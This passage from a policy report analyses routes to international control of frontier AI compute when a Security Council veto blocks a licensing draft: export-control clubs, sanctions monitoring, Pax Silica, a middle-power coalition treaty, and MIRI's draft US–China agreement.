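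For the export rule, the EU could add more chips and equipment to the dual-use list and urge national authorities to refuse sales to unapproved data centres. To make refusal compulsory, it would probably need a sanctions decision, which any of the 27 governments could block.

Suppose an American company then trained a model in Texas with three times the permitted compute and no safety check. The Commission could keep the model off the European market and fine the company for selling it there anyway. But if the company used the model only in its own laboratories, or built a system from it solely for the Pentagon, EU law would give the Commission no way to stop it.

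## Export-control groups and other clubs of states

A handful of governments acting together could control exports of both chipmaking machines and finished chips. On their own, European governments can restrict the machines but have little control over the chips. Each supplier state can already restrict exports under its own law, so a group of them needs neither a Security Council vote nor a treaty, and it can exclude any government likely to obstruct it.

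AI chips suit joint export controls unusually well. Belfield compares them with the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control together. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Fewer governments therefore have to agree, and a buyer they turn away has fewer other suppliers. Governments can also impose controls quickly. The United States published its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, and the last took effect two weeks later.

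### How a club controls exports

Export-control groups work in much the same way whether the goods are centrifuges or chips. The member states agree on a list that describes each item by its technical properties, so a manufacturer cannot escape the controls by renaming a product. Each government then writes the list into its own law and checks the buyer and the intended use before licensing a sale.

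When a member of an export-control group refuses an export, it tells the other members. Suppose Japan blocks the sale of an etching machine to a Chinese factory. The factory will probably ask an American supplier next, and if the United States approves the sale, the only effect of Japan's refusal is that a Japanese company loses an order. The groups therefore have rules against undercutting (approving a sale that another member has refused), though these vary a good deal in strength.

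| Club | Members | Russia and China | If one member objects to a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM, 1949–1994 | 17 at the end | Both outside | Others may not sell a listed item without unanimous agreement |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, since 1975 | 48 | Both inside | Others should consult the member that refused before selling |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | 42 | Russia inside, China outside | Others may sell, but should report it afterwards |

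All three groups adopted consensus, so a club that states formed to avoid a veto can end up with one of its own. That veto can either preserve controls or prevent new ones. In COCOM, a single member could block an exceptional sale, while in Wassenaar a single member can keep a new item off the control list and so leave it uncontrolled. A compute club could require consensus for exceptions but let a majority add new chips to the list.

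### COCOM

In November 1949 the United States and several West European governments agreed to coordinate their controls on trade with the Soviet bloc. Their Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) met in Paris and operated without a treaty. It eventually included every NATO state except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It kept separate lists for arms, nuclear goods and industrial products with military uses. COCOM was already operating when the General Assembly recommended the 1951 embargo on China.

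A COCOM member that wanted to sell a listed product could ask the others for an exception, and they granted most requests. In the 1970s the United States, which had pressed its allies to be strict, asked for more exceptions than any other member. Michael Mastanduno argues in *Economic Containment*, his 1992 history of COCOM, that the controls held best when the United States followed them itself.

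The best-known breach of COCOM's controls began in the early 1980s, when Japan's Toshiba Machine shipped computer-controlled milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard, with controllers supplied by Norway's Kongsberg. Toshiba Machine had told Japanese officials that the equipment was simpler than it was. The US Navy believed that the machines helped the Soviet Union make quieter submarine propellers, although Soviet submarines had already been getting quieter. COCOM could not punish anyone. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year, and in 1988 the US Congress shut the company and Kongsberg's trading arm out of the American market for three years.

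Scholars disagree about what the embargo achieved. The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson concluded in 1968 that it had done little to slow Soviet growth or weapons programmes. By the 1980s Soviet computers were years behind Western ones. The controls probably contributed, but so did central planning, and the two effects are hard to separate. A panel of the US National Academies estimated that controls cost the American economy about $9 billion in 1985. COCOM's members accepted such costs because they shared an adversary and most of them relied on the United States for their defence. They closed COCOM in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

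### Nuclear suppliers and the Wassenaar Arrangement

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that contained plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor. Seven supplier states began meeting in London the following year and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They included the Soviet Union and France, though France had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their guidelines, published in 1978, made sales of listed items conditional on international safeguards. In 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the group added dual-use goods and asked most buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear material.

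The Nuclear Suppliers Group had mixed results. France dropped plans to supply plants for separating plutonium to South Korea and Pakistan, largely under American pressure, but Pakistan built a bomb anyway, using stolen centrifuge designs and parts that its agents bought from European companies. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in the group during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. The United States and China might likewise join a club that kept frontier compute away from unlicensed developers, although China has no such reason to join one whose main purpose is to hold it back.

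Wassenaar, which replaced COCOM, shows the risk of including a rival. Russia remained a member after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Western governments blamed it for blocking updates to the shared control list. Several of them then adopted matching national controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology, starting with Spain in 2023 and followed by France, Britain and Canada in 2024. The United States issued similar controls that September. To encourage other countries to adopt equivalent rules, it let companies export many of the items without a licence to those that had done so.

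This approach worked because Russia supplied hardly any of the goods in question, so its refusal to control them made little difference. Member states did not have to leave Wassenaar or expel Russia.

### The North Korea monitoring team

The closest precedent for a compute group is the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which monitors sanctions on North Korea. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that had done this work. The following month, 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024) argued for moving the work outside the UN, because governments with no interest in keeping the sanctions should not have a decisive say in monitoring them. In October eleven states did this by creating the MSMT: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

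The team investigates breaches of the UN sanctions and publishes its findings. It uses public sources and information from its member governments. Its first report, on North Korea's military cooperation with Russia, appeared in May 2025, fourteen months after the veto. A second report, on cyber operations, followed that October, and a third, on workers abroad, in September 2026.

MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work in at least 17 countries, mostly China and Russia, and that they earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. These ranges are wide, but the report also gives details governments can check, such as a Russian scheme that brings in workers on student visas. Before publishing, the team notified 35 governments and gave them a chance to respond.

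Member governments can use such findings in their own sanctions. In an October 2026 statement, eleven countries and the EU highlighted the team's work and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber operations and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

North Korea calls the team a "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). Supporters of the sanctions have also questioned its standing. In Voice of America's *New body to monitor North Korea sanctions enforcement faces doubts about legitimacy* (2024), sanctions specialist Arnold predicted that many states, especially those most exposed to North Korean evasion, would not find it credible without a Council mandate.

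38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) points out that Russian and Chinese experts on the old panel had challenged its findings, which was inconvenient but made the conclusions they did accept more persuasive. It also warns that members of the new monitoring team may be lenient with China to protect their trade. It expects neutral governments to avoid involvement with the team, and multinational companies to take more notice of it because they fear losing access to Western finance. The Lowy Institute's *Monitoring without mandate* (2025) recommends letting other states contribute data and suggestions. The team's members still want the Council to restore the panel, according to the British foreign ministry's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*.

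A compute group could copy the team's methods, including advance notice to the governments it names. But the team monitors duties that every UN member already has, because the Council's sanctions on North Korea are still in force. If a veto defeated a compute resolution from the start, a monitoring group could only measure other countries' training runs against a limit its own members had chosen.

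### American chip controls and the allies

The United States began the present controls on AI chips, and a small club of states formed around them. Its October 2022 rules required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines that make them. American toolmakers feared that Dutch and Japanese competitors would take their customers. In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding but did not publish its terms. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July, and the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's deep-ultraviolet lithography machines in September. The Dutch government had kept ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China since 2019.

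The Dutch rules came eleven months after the American ones, even though the three governments involved were friendly and the gap they needed to close was obvious. Chinese factories bought heavily in the meantime.

The United States can also act without its allies' agreement. Under its foreign direct product rule, a product made abroad with American technology, software or equipment may need an American licence. A Taiwanese factory making processors for a Chinese designer typically uses all three. If it ships the processors without a required licence, the United States can fine it or cut it off from American tools. The United States used the rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and applied it to advanced AI chips in 2022. It extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, but exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries whose controls it considered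 adequate.

The MATCH Act, a bill that senators from both parties introduced in April 2026, would give the US government 150 days, and in some cases 90 more, to persuade allies to match its export controls. If talks failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict allied companies' equipment itself, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). Repairs and software updates at designated Chinese factories would also need American licences, which officials would normally refuse. ASML, the Dutch equipment maker, expects about a fifth of this year's sales to come from China.

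The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*. On 4 December, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Jetten would appeal directly to Congress. The dispute is largely about who sets the controls, since the Netherlands already licenses some of the machines the bill covers.

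### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a grouping to secure the supply chains behind AI. It began with seven signatories and had 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* counted 26 in November. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the Netherlands joined in June, the same week it was lobbying in Washington against the MATCH Act. Germany, India, the United Arab Emirates and the EU are also members, so the group includes both major suppliers and some of the customers who most want chips.

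On 15 November, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine other members: Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, India, Israel, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure a "shared endeavor". The signatories reaffirmed their cooperation in enforcing each member's own rules and agreed to set up working groups, including one on the security of AI.

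Pax Silica is not yet an export-control club like COCOM. Its declaration contains no common list of controlled goods and sets no binding export limits, as the Chinese outlet 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) points out. It also doesn't mention training runs or safety tests. Its working groups could draw up a list and tell each other which export licences they refuse, but members would first have to agree that the group's purpose includes safety as well as supply and security.

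*Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that, on the day of the signing, the US Commerce Department issued its own rule to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in third-country data centres. For now, the detailed controls on compute come from the US government.

### What the G7, the OECD and safety institutes can coordinate

Other groups have no power to withhold chips but can do technical work that any licensing system would need. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a reporting system in which companies explain how they follow the code. The OECD's definition of an AI system has also shaped the EU's AI Act. Similar agreement on how to count the operations in a training run would prevent a developer from reporting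 8 × 10^25 to one government and 1.2 × 10^26 to another for the same run.

Government AI safety institutes began forming a network in 2024. Its early members included Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the EU. The institutes have tested the same models in joint exercises and compared their methods. If they agreed on tests for dangerous abilities, a licensing authority in Seoul could rely on results from London instead of repeating the tests.

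The OECD, the network and the G7 all depend on voluntary cooperation, and none of them can force a company to hand over a model or close a data centre. The G7's members can coordinate stronger measures under their own laws, as they did with sanctions on Russia in 2022, but only while they agree.

### Is a supplier club a cartel?

Critics see these clubs as cartels that serve their most powerful member. China objected to the San Francisco Declaration as an "exclusive" grouping, and allies have made similar complaints. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) cites a Euronews report that France described Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe". Under a draft State Department letter described in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), governments could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with it. Kazakhstan belongs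 to both Pax Silica and China's new AI organisation and would presumably have to choose, but it is unclear whether Washington sent the letter.

The leader can also change the rules for its own reasons, so an ally that helps enforce American controls has no guarantee of keeping its own access. Brookings notes that in 2025 the United States required licences for Nvidia's H20 chips in China and later reversed the decision. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until Washington lifted the order.

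Defenders reply that a club can publish its entry criteria and admit anyone who meets them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group publishes the factors it considers, such as whether an applicant has effective export controls, and it admitted China in 2004. But existing members still decide whom to admit. China has opposed India's application since 2016, citing India's absence from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though the group granted India a trade exemption in 2008.

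The reply is stronger if the club separates access to chips from membership. As in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, it could promise sales to any country that passed the same safety checks, even one that did not want to join. It could also give reasons for each refusal and let an outside panel review them. A supplier that wanted to protect its own AI companies would then find it harder to claim safety as the reason for a refusal. Outsiders would still not have written the criteria, but they would know what they had to do to get the chips.

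### The licensing draft if the club's leader vetoes it

If China vetoed the licensing draft, an American-led chip club could adopt most of the draft's export rule within months. The members would add approved data centres to their licensing conditions and tell each other which licences they had refused. If the United States cast the veto, it could also block the rule in any club it belonged to that worked by consensus.

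The other suppliers could then adopt matching national rules, as states did to get around Russia in Wassenaar. Japan, South Korea, Britain and the Netherlands could each require licenses for training runs above 10^26 operations on their territory. But Russia had hardly mattered to the trade in quantum computers and chipmaking tools, whereas the United States hosts most frontier runs, which these rules would not cover.

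The export rule would be more powerful but much more dangerous for the supplier states. American data centres use processors made in Taiwan, often with South Korean memory. The suppliers could in principle demand proof of a safety check before each shipment, because an American export licence does not oblige a foreign company to sell. But Taiwan and South Korea both depend on the United States for their security. Brookings says Washington might respond even to a modest joint AI project by middle powers with conditions on chip supplies, pressure through security ties or trade measures on semiconductors. It advises middle powers not to use their place in the supply chain as a weapon.

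A monitoring group is more realistic. Suppose a company in Texas trained a model without a licence, using three times the permitted compute. Willing governments could collect the same outside evidence as a body created by the UN General Assembly, send their findings to the US government, and publish them with its reply. South Korea, which American troops help defend against North Korea, would then have to decide whether to keep supplying memory chips for the company's next data centre.

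## A coalition treaty led by middle powers

South Korea would have less to fear from withholding memory chips if a treaty among middle powers committed Japan, the Netherlands and twenty other governments to act on the same day. Most middle powers have no realistic chance of building the most powerful AI systems first. They would still suffer if one of those systems escaped its developer's control, and if it stayed under control, they would depend on the goodwill of the country that owned it. Supporters conclude that middle powers should accept limits themselves and then penalize countries that stay outside the treaty, without waiting for the United States or China to agree.

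*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is the closest middle powers have come to a common position. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched it with Norway's prime minister on 21 September. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. They want companies to test models before release, and they ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and convene governments when a system crosses agreed capability thresholds. The call is not binding and does not restrict chip sales. Britain did not join, as Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) points out, although its prime minister has promised British leadership on a global AI agreement.

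### The 2025 coalition agreement

A proposal published in 2025 goes much further, aiming to prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task. According to the proposal, once AI systems do most AI research themselves, the leading developer's advantage can only grow, until no rival can resist it. Earlier work by the same team describes what a middle power is likely to do otherwise, which it calls the "Vassal's Wager". The middle power allies itself with one superpower, hoping that this superpower will win and then respect its independence. Even if both happen, the middle power has little influence over whether the winner's systems are safe.

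Members of the coalition would impose comprehensive controls on exports of AI hardware and software, and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. They would also accept a system for verifying that nobody was doing forbidden research. For this system, the proposal cites Articles IV to IX of the agreement drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. The coalition treaty is meant to add a way to press unwilling states into joining, which a verification agreement lacks.

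The treaty would set red lines for AI research and a penalty for crossing each one. A country that allowed research beyond the first line would face tighter export controls. More dangerous work would bring targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and eventually complete economic isolation. Countries would know the penalties in advance, and because all members would apply them together, a target would find it harder to single out one member for revenge. Members would treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and could claim a right of self-defence.

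The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, a government could sign without bearing the burdens of a coalition too weak to achieve anything. The proposal predicts that membership will become more attractive as the coalition grows. In the most hopeful scenario, one superpower joins because doing so would badly weaken the other, which then has little choice but to join too.

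### Who could bring it into force

An obvious founding group would be the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Canada. The table compares it with alternatives, using rounded 2025 estimates of population and GDP at market exchange rates.

| Coalition | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada | 29% | 9% | No |
| The same five with India | 32% | 27% | Yes |
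| The same five with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 32% | 21% | Yes |
| EU and India only | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Taiwan | 7% | 3% | No |

The five founders produce about $34 trillion of the world's $117 trillion GDP, well above the treaty's GDP threshold. Adjusting for differences in prices lowers their share to about 22 per cent, which is still enough. But they have only about 735 million people, and the treaty needs about 1.65 billion. Adding other rich countries would barely help, since Australia has 27 million people and Norway fewer than 6 million. The signatories of the September call named by Hindustan Times also fall short, with about 9 per cent of the world's population even if the whole EU is counted.

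India alone would close the gap. Without India, the founders would need four other very large countries, or five if Pakistan stayed out and Ethiopia and Mexico joined instead. In practice, India would come close to having a veto over the treaty's entry into force, although no state would have a formal one.

The thresholds measure economic and political weight, which is only loosely related to control over chips. The EU and India could bring the treaty into force by themselves, and it would then cover ASML's lithography machines but not the leading chip factories or most memory production. The four suppliers in the last row could do far more to interrupt production, yet they meet neither threshold. A better rule might add a third condition, such as requiring the main exporters of at least two essential components to have joined. Taiwan could take part as a separate customs territory, the status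 under which it entered the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2002.

### What the populous states might ask in return

The Montreal Protocol gives some idea of what India might want in return for joining. India and China both stayed out of the original 1987 agreement because they thought it would make poorer countries pay for damage that richer ones had mostly caused. In 1990 its members set up a fund to help developing countries switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. A compute treaty would probably need a similar fund, guaranteed chip supplies for approved data centres, and votes that reflected population as well as wealth.

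India might still prefer to stay outside the coalition. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an Indian commentary in The Tribune, criticises Washington and Beijing for setting terms between themselves, but also suggests that their competition for markets could give India leverage. A coalition that restricted AI services from both countries would reduce that leverage. Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil have signed the agreement that founded China's AI organisation, so they may want to keep using cheap Chinese models. The coalition could exempt models below a certain capability, but broader exemptions would give the United States and China less reason to join.

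### Trade with countries outside the treaty

A coalition treaty could not oblige the United States to license OpenAI, or oblige China to admit inspectors. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty "does not create either obligations or rights for a third State without its consent". The United States never ratified the Convention, but it accepts this rule, which also binds states as customary law. The coalition could still decide what its members buy from or sell to outsiders.

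The Montreal Protocol did this in stages. Its members stopped importing the main ozone-damaging chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with them, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Non-members that showed they were respecting the limits could be exempted from the trade bans.

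These distinctions apply quite well to AI. Processors are like the chemicals, because customs officers can find and count them in a shipment. An American cloud service is more like a refrigerator, because a government can tell roughly where it comes from and order companies not to buy it. But a car that engineers designed with an unlicensed model is like a cleaned circuit board, because nothing in the finished product shows how they made it. A copied model may be even harder to stop, because it can cross a border as a file.

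The Chemical Weapons Convention bars members from transferring chemicals on its two strictest lists to non-members. Members may transfer chemicals on a third list, which includes some with large commercial markets, to non-members if the buyer's government certifies that they will go only to permitted uses. A compute treaty could similarly ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to non-members and require certificates for weaker ones.

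The Chemical Weapons Convention put some pressure even on the United States. The Senate approved ratification in April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect. American chemical companies had lobbied for it, partly because they would otherwise have lost export sales. This is encouraging for the coalition, but the United States had helped write that treaty and its president wanted to join, whereas the present administration rejects the main idea behind a compute treaty.

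Most of the likely members also have obligations to the United States and China under WTO agreements, which generally prohibit export bans and discrimination between members. A new treaty among some WTO members does not cancel their obligations to the others, so the coalition would have to rely on exceptions, such as those for protecting human life or essential security interests. When China challenged American chip controls at the WTO in 2022, the United States replied that national security was not for the WTO to judge. That position would make it awkward for the United States to deny the coalition the same defence.

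### One organisation for the world's compute

A 2026 proposal on an online forum would replace trade pressure between many states with a new body, the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. The proposal has a single author, and no government has adopted it. The organisation would gather most frontier compute into a few secure sites, starting with existing training centres. Developers would have to use these sites for any AI research above a compute limit, which would fall as better algorithms made smaller runs more dangerous.

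The proposed compute organisation would take its decision rules from the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany, Italy and the three Benelux countries founded by treaty in 1951. Its executive, the High Authority, could give binding orders to coal and steel companies by majority vote and fine those that disobeyed. A council of ministers had to approve some important decisions, and an assembly could dismiss the whole executive. The compute organisation would have a similarly strong executive at first and later return some control of computing power to member states.

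Members would also be able to act against the organisation. If about 30 per cent of them agreed, they could shut down a data centre remotely, though the author says the threshold might need to be above 50 per cent. The lower threshold would let a minority stop a dangerous project even if most members refused to act. The organisation could respond to a state's minor breaches by cutting off access to its best models, and to the worst breaches by reducing the state's access to computing in general. Individual states would keep the option of bombing a site in an extreme case, so the author wants the sites far from cities.

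Governments can set up a powerful body quickly, as six of them did with the European Coal and Steel Community. France proposed it in May 1950, the six signed the treaty eleven months later, and its High Authority was working by August 1952. But the High Authority's power had limits. In 1959, when unsold coal was piling up, it asked for emergency powers over production and trade, and the ministers refused.

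Membership is a more serious difference. Britain, then Western Europe's largest coal producer, stayed out of the community. The community could still serve its main purpose, making war between France and Germany impossible, because both had joined. But the United States and China host around 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to ECFR's *Capability club*. If the compute organisation began with Europe's largest economies or the Benelux countries, as the paper suggests, it would control only a small share of the world's compute.

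To bring in the others, the author wants France, Britain and the EU to warn that they may intervene against dangerous AI projects, and wants France and Britain to strengthen their nuclear forces to make the warnings credible. The author is unsure whether this would do more good than harm.

### Pooling purchases to keep a choice

Brookings proposes a more modest goal for middle powers, which is to keep enough capacity and bargaining power to choose between suppliers, without trying to stop the United States or China. The middle powers would share the most expensive work, such as large training runs, computing centres and testing, while each country controlled how it used the results.

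Public purchasing would pay for much of this. EU authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, whereas the EU's July 2026 tender for large AI computing centres offered up to €10 billion in public money. Brookings proposes that participating governments reserve a fixed share of their purchases in areas such as telecommunications, defence and robotics, and open their tenders to one another's companies. Members would get access to the shared facilities in return for contributing, and lose it if they stopped. A supermajority would approve the major allocations, so that no single member could control or block them.

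Brookings compares Airbus with Gaia-X, a project meant to connect European cloud services. Airbus had capital, a company responsible for delivery and firm orders from airlines. Gaia-X had a standards association and little money, and it produced no serious competitor to the American cloud companies. The September call has even less backing than Gaia-X had.

Brookings' best evidence that dependence is dangerous is the American order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. A foreign hospital or power company that relied on either model would have lost access because of a decision its own government had no say in. But American users lost access too, so the episode is weak evidence that the United States would cut off an ally to punish it.

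The Brookings plan could make a coalition treaty less fragile, though only slowly, by giving members other sources of computing power. Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings recommends building on, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so it would remain subject to American export rules. Europe's new computing centres are unlikely to open before mid-2028. The two plans also have different aims. The coalition agreement would require members to restrict AI services from outsiders and give up superintelligence, while Brookings wants them to keep buying from American companies and to use Chinese models where these are cheap and secure.

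PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU would make access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests before release and independent audits. This would extend the EU's approach to a much larger market without requiring anyone to withhold chips. Like EU law, it would not cover systems that a company used only in its own laboratories.

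### Retaliation and defection

The coalition's likely members depend on the United States, the country they would be trying to influence. Japan, South Korea and much of Europe rely on American troops for their defence, and three American companies supply about 70 per cent of Europe's cloud services. Several likely members have also signed the San Francisco Declaration, which calls for coordinated action against "economic coercion" and supply-chain disruptions, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The State Department would surely describe a coalition chip embargo as both.

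A critic of the 2025 proposal made two good points. American or Chinese leaders who thought superintelligence was two to five years away would accept enormous economic losses for a chance to get it first. The United States could also pressure coalition members one at a time to make leaving early look attractive.

Alex Amadori, who helped write the proposal, accepted much of this. He said he would be surprised if the coalition formed so quickly that it never had to use any of its penalties. He thought that in a bad scenario, harsh economic measures could slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to prepare military deterrence. He conceded that the first version had not dealt with pressure on individual members, and suggested very heavy penalties for defecting. Above all, he argued that the coalition needs leaders who are deeply convinced of the danger, including the danger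 that the United States and China will permanently dominate everyone else. He also said that most people do not know companies are trying to build superintelligence and would object if they knew, so awareness campaigns could change public opinion.

Members would need very strong conviction to withstand the kind of pressure Canada faced in June 2025, when President Trump broke off trade talks over its digital services tax. Canada dropped the tax two days later. Penalties for defecting would be less effective against an important supplier. If South Korea resumed memory sales to the United States and the coalition punished it with an embargo, the other members would lose their main source of memory. A fund that compensated suppliers for lost sales and foreign tariffs would give them a better reason to stay.

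The EU would also be a weak point, because Washington would only have to persuade one of its 27 governments to veto a move from export controls to sanctions. The treaty would therefore have to make each penalty automatic, which would make some parliaments hesitate to ratify it.

A related objection is that developers could move to countries outside the treaty. MIRI replies that an agreement can work without every country joining if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Middle powers have most of the factories and much of the equipment, but the largest cloud companies are American. The coalition's proposers have themselves written that a few suppliers could delay a superpower's programme, but it would probably build its own supply chain within a few years.

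Given these risks, Forethought published a plan in which middle powers would help the United States and bargain for continued access to its best AI. If the United States refused, the middle powers would have to be willing to turn to China. The plan avoids an immediate confrontation, but it helps one side in the race that the coalition's supporters want to stop.

### The self-defence clause

Even if self-defence could lawfully cover AI research, which is doubtful, the clause might make war more likely. Progress towards superintelligence takes place inside buildings and computer files, so it is harder to see than a missile launch. A government could sincerely misjudge a rival's progress, or use claims of forbidden research in a rival's data centre as an excuse to attack. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist.

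Amadori thinks military deterrence by middle powers has a good chance of working. But the same team earlier called nuclear deterrence against AI projects extremely shaky, because the red lines would be vague and there would be no gradual steps. A government that expected an attack might also hide or disperse its computers, which would make them harder to inspect.

The clause would permit but not require members to use force. A member that did not want to join an attack might still suffer retaliation, especially if it hosted the attacker's aircraft. Japan, whose constitution renounces war, and neutral states such as Austria would find such a treaty very hard to ratify. The sponsors could put the clause in a separate protocol, or drop it and keep the trade measures.

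### The licensing draft with five founders and India

If the United States vetoed the licensing draft, the five founders could turn it into a coalition treaty without the self-defence clause. They could immediately require licences for training runs above 10^26 operations on their own territory. The restrictions on trade with outsiders would wait until India joined, perhaps in return for a guaranteed supply of chips and a share of the fund.

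The company in Texas then trains its unlicensed model with three times the permitted compute. The first penalty requires every member to refuse to supply that company's data centres with chips and chipmaking equipment. This is narrower than cutting off the whole United States, and the company could get the supplies back by passing a safety check. Washington might respond with a tariff on Korean cars and offer to remove it once memory chip shipments resumed. The fund could cover some of the carmakers' losses but could not replace the American troops in South Korea.

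## A United States–China agreement, or national control alone

Middle powers could make an unlicensed training run in Texas more expensive, but only the US government could order it stopped. Every route around the veto has this limit, and two groups have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Researchers at MIRI think the United States and China must reach an agreement before any institution can control compute, and that most other countries would then follow. The US government thinks each country should regulate its own developers and that no global body should hold the technology back.

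### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published a full draft treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the limit in the licensing draft. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the treaty's limit to train DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, so companies could not repeat some past runs.

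A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to submit its code and training data and use only approved techniques. It would also need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors could refuse. Smaller runs would need no permission.

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalent chips together outside a monitored site. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and need around a week to perform 10^22 operations, so a secret training run of 10^24 operations would take them about two years. Governments would have 120 days to find larger clusters and move them to declared sites. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued for four years, a run at the 10^24 limit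 could produce a model as capable as one that takes about 8 × 10^25 operations to train today.

A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check how owners used them and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could act alone to change a FLOP threshold, but only for thirty days. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would supervise the body.

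| Decision | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Changing a FLOP threshold | The technical body proposes a change, and either council member can veto it |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Both council members must agree; the host then has 24 hours to give access |
| Settling a dispute | The accused state must respond within five days; the council can then order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions |
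| Amending the treaty | An amendment takes effect once all council members agree |
| Leaving the treaty | A state gives twelve months' notice, and removes or disables its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |

The council needs consensus for all these decisions except a state's own choice to leave, and an accused member does not have to step aside. The United States could therefore block an inspection in Texas, and China could block one in Shenzhen. Scher and colleagues based their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which no single state can block an inspection. Their draft gives two states a veto, compared with five on the UN Security Council.

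They give two reasons for having so few deciding states. The first is that AI changes quickly, and every extra member is another government that could block a new limit. The second is that no agreement can work without the two countries that lead in AI. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused, the two could use their influence, offers of access to AI and, if necessary, sanctions to bring in nearly everyone else. Taiwan could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

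An agreement between the United States and China could also make a Security Council resolution possible again. The governments most likely to veto the licensing draft would then have reason to support something like it. The Council could make their terms binding on every UN member, although Russia could still veto the resolution.

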